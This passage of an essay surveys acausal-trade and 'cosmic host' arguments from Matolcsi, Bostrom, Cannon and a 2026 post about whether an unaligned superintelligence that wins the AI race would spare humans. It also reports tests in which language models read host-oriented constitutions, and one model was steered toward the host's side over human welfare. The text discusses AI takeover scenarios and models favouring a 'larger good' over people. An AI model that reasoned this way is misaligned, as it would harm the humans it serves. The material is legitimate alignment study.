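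The author asks the AI to spend only one part in a billion of the universe on being kind. If the AI valued the reward as much as its whole universe, a slightly greater than one-in-a-billion chance of being in a test would be enough to justify this. The author suggests that the reward could be vastly larger, in which case almost any probability would be enough. But simulators who want something other than kindness could make the same kind of offer, and it would also work at almost any probability.

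Matolcsi raised this difficulty in the comments, asking how the AI would know who the simulators were and what they wanted. They might, he said, be crystal people who care only that nobody breaks rocks. He would ordinarily expect an AI to recognise "agent" as a natural category, but an AI that suspects someone of distorting its logic can't rely on that. It also can't know whether it should help agents at all, or whether it should help only those that already exist. He granted that this objection applies to some extent to every such trade, including his own.

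*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* answered that the AI should be kind to all weaker agents, since about 10²² stars are in reach, enough for humans, octopuses and insects. Matolcsi replied that there wouldn't be enough room if "agent" and "existing" could mean anything. If each kind of claimant got a billionth of the universe, a billion kinds would use up everything. The AI might start with the simplest guesses about what the simulators want, but perhaps longer descriptions are more likely in a world with different logic. The paper also argued that evolution would rarely produce beings who love misery, and Matolcsi pointed out that beings in a world with different logic needn't have evolved.

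Matolcsi suggested starting with a small, natural set of partners that most of its members would also choose. His example was the winners of the AI race, both human groups and unaligned AIs, in all the quantum branches that have separated since the release of ChatGPT. Once they had made a deal, their coalition could bargain with winners in branches that separated earlier, then with agents in worlds that differ in other ways, and finally with agents in worlds where logic differs. He took this idea largely from a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

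Starting with a small coalition makes it much easier to say who the partners are and what they want, but it brings back Soares's objection about coincidences. If unaligned AIs win in practically every branch since ChatGPT, the first coalition contains almost nobody who wants to protect people. Including earlier branches could add more human winners, but would make the set less obvious. In either case, any protection for humans would come from partners who value them, long before the coalition became universal. Matolcsi agreed that trade across different logics was worth trying eventually, but thought there was "a decent chance that it basically won't work at all".

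### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft paper in outline form, Bostrom (2024) considers what a universal code would mean for people about to build superintelligence. The "cosmic host" is the entity or set of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Bostrom thinks it probably exists, and it could include galactic civilizations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. Like an acausal trader, the host could influence places it can't reach. Its members might share norms because they developed in similar ways, deal with each other directly, or model each other's choices.

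Bostrom concludes that people have moral and practical reasons to build a superintelligence that becomes a "good cosmic citizen", one that is modest, cooperative and respects the norms among powerful agents. He doesn't specify the norms. Votes on them might be allotted by person, by civilization or by joule of free energy, or the powerful might get more votes. He thinks we shouldn't insist on whichever scheme appeals to us. Humanity would have some say if each civilization had one vote, but practically none if votes were allotted by energy.

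A universal norm could exist and still count against us, because the host might not want people to succeed at alignment. Bostrom thinks human values are fairly easy to satisfy, since most people would prefer a guaranteed galaxy to a 1% chance of a hundred. If failed alignment usually produced AIs with varied, competing goals that required a lot of resources, the host would have reason to prefer that we succeed. But if failures everywhere tended to produce the same goal, and most of the host's members were AIs with that goal, they might well prefer that we fail too. Bostrom also thinks the host would probably dislike delays that made it much more likely that nobody on Earth ever builds superintelligence.

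Like Alexander's essay, the paper can be read in religious terms. In *God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024), Lincoln Cannon treats it as further evidence that one can't coherently trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. Cannon's argument would give us more reason to believe that a host exists, but not that it protects us.

The 2026 post *What can we say about the cosmic host* sets out the assumptions that Bostrom's outline leaves implicit. Advanced civilizations must be rational in some sense, able to coordinate over vast distances, and have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Some of those preferences must give us reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. The post gives reasons to doubt several of these assumptions. Civilizations might hide from one another, merge into their surroundings,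 or sleep for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for them to compute more efficiently. Those that can't communicate could coordinate only if they reasoned alike, as in Oesterheld's proposal. And if a rule holds only because the strong can impose it with almost no effort, the post calls it domination rather than a norm.

The post also asks whether humans could strike a bargain of their own. Humans can decide whether to build an AI that cares about cosmic norms, and in return the AI might preserve them, using a tiny share of its resources. The AI would have reason to honour this bargain only if it cared about the wider universe and thought that its treatment of its makers was evidence of how similar AIs elsewhere treat theirs. The post calls this part of its argument half-baked.

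*What can we say about the cosmic host* reports early tests of how language models respond to the idea. A group of simulated delegates drafted constitutions for an AI, some assuming a 10% probability that the cosmic host and its norms exist and others 90%. Models then read a constitution and chose what to do in 30 moral scenarios, many of which set human welfare against some larger good. GPT-5.1 generally chose to reduce suffering, and Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured humans. Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest to steer, choosing the host's side more often after reading the 90% version. The follow-up post *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* warns that the samples are small and that the models may be matching patterns rather than reasoning. The models were also given a description of what the host would want, whereas an AI that had taken over Earth would have to work that out for itself.
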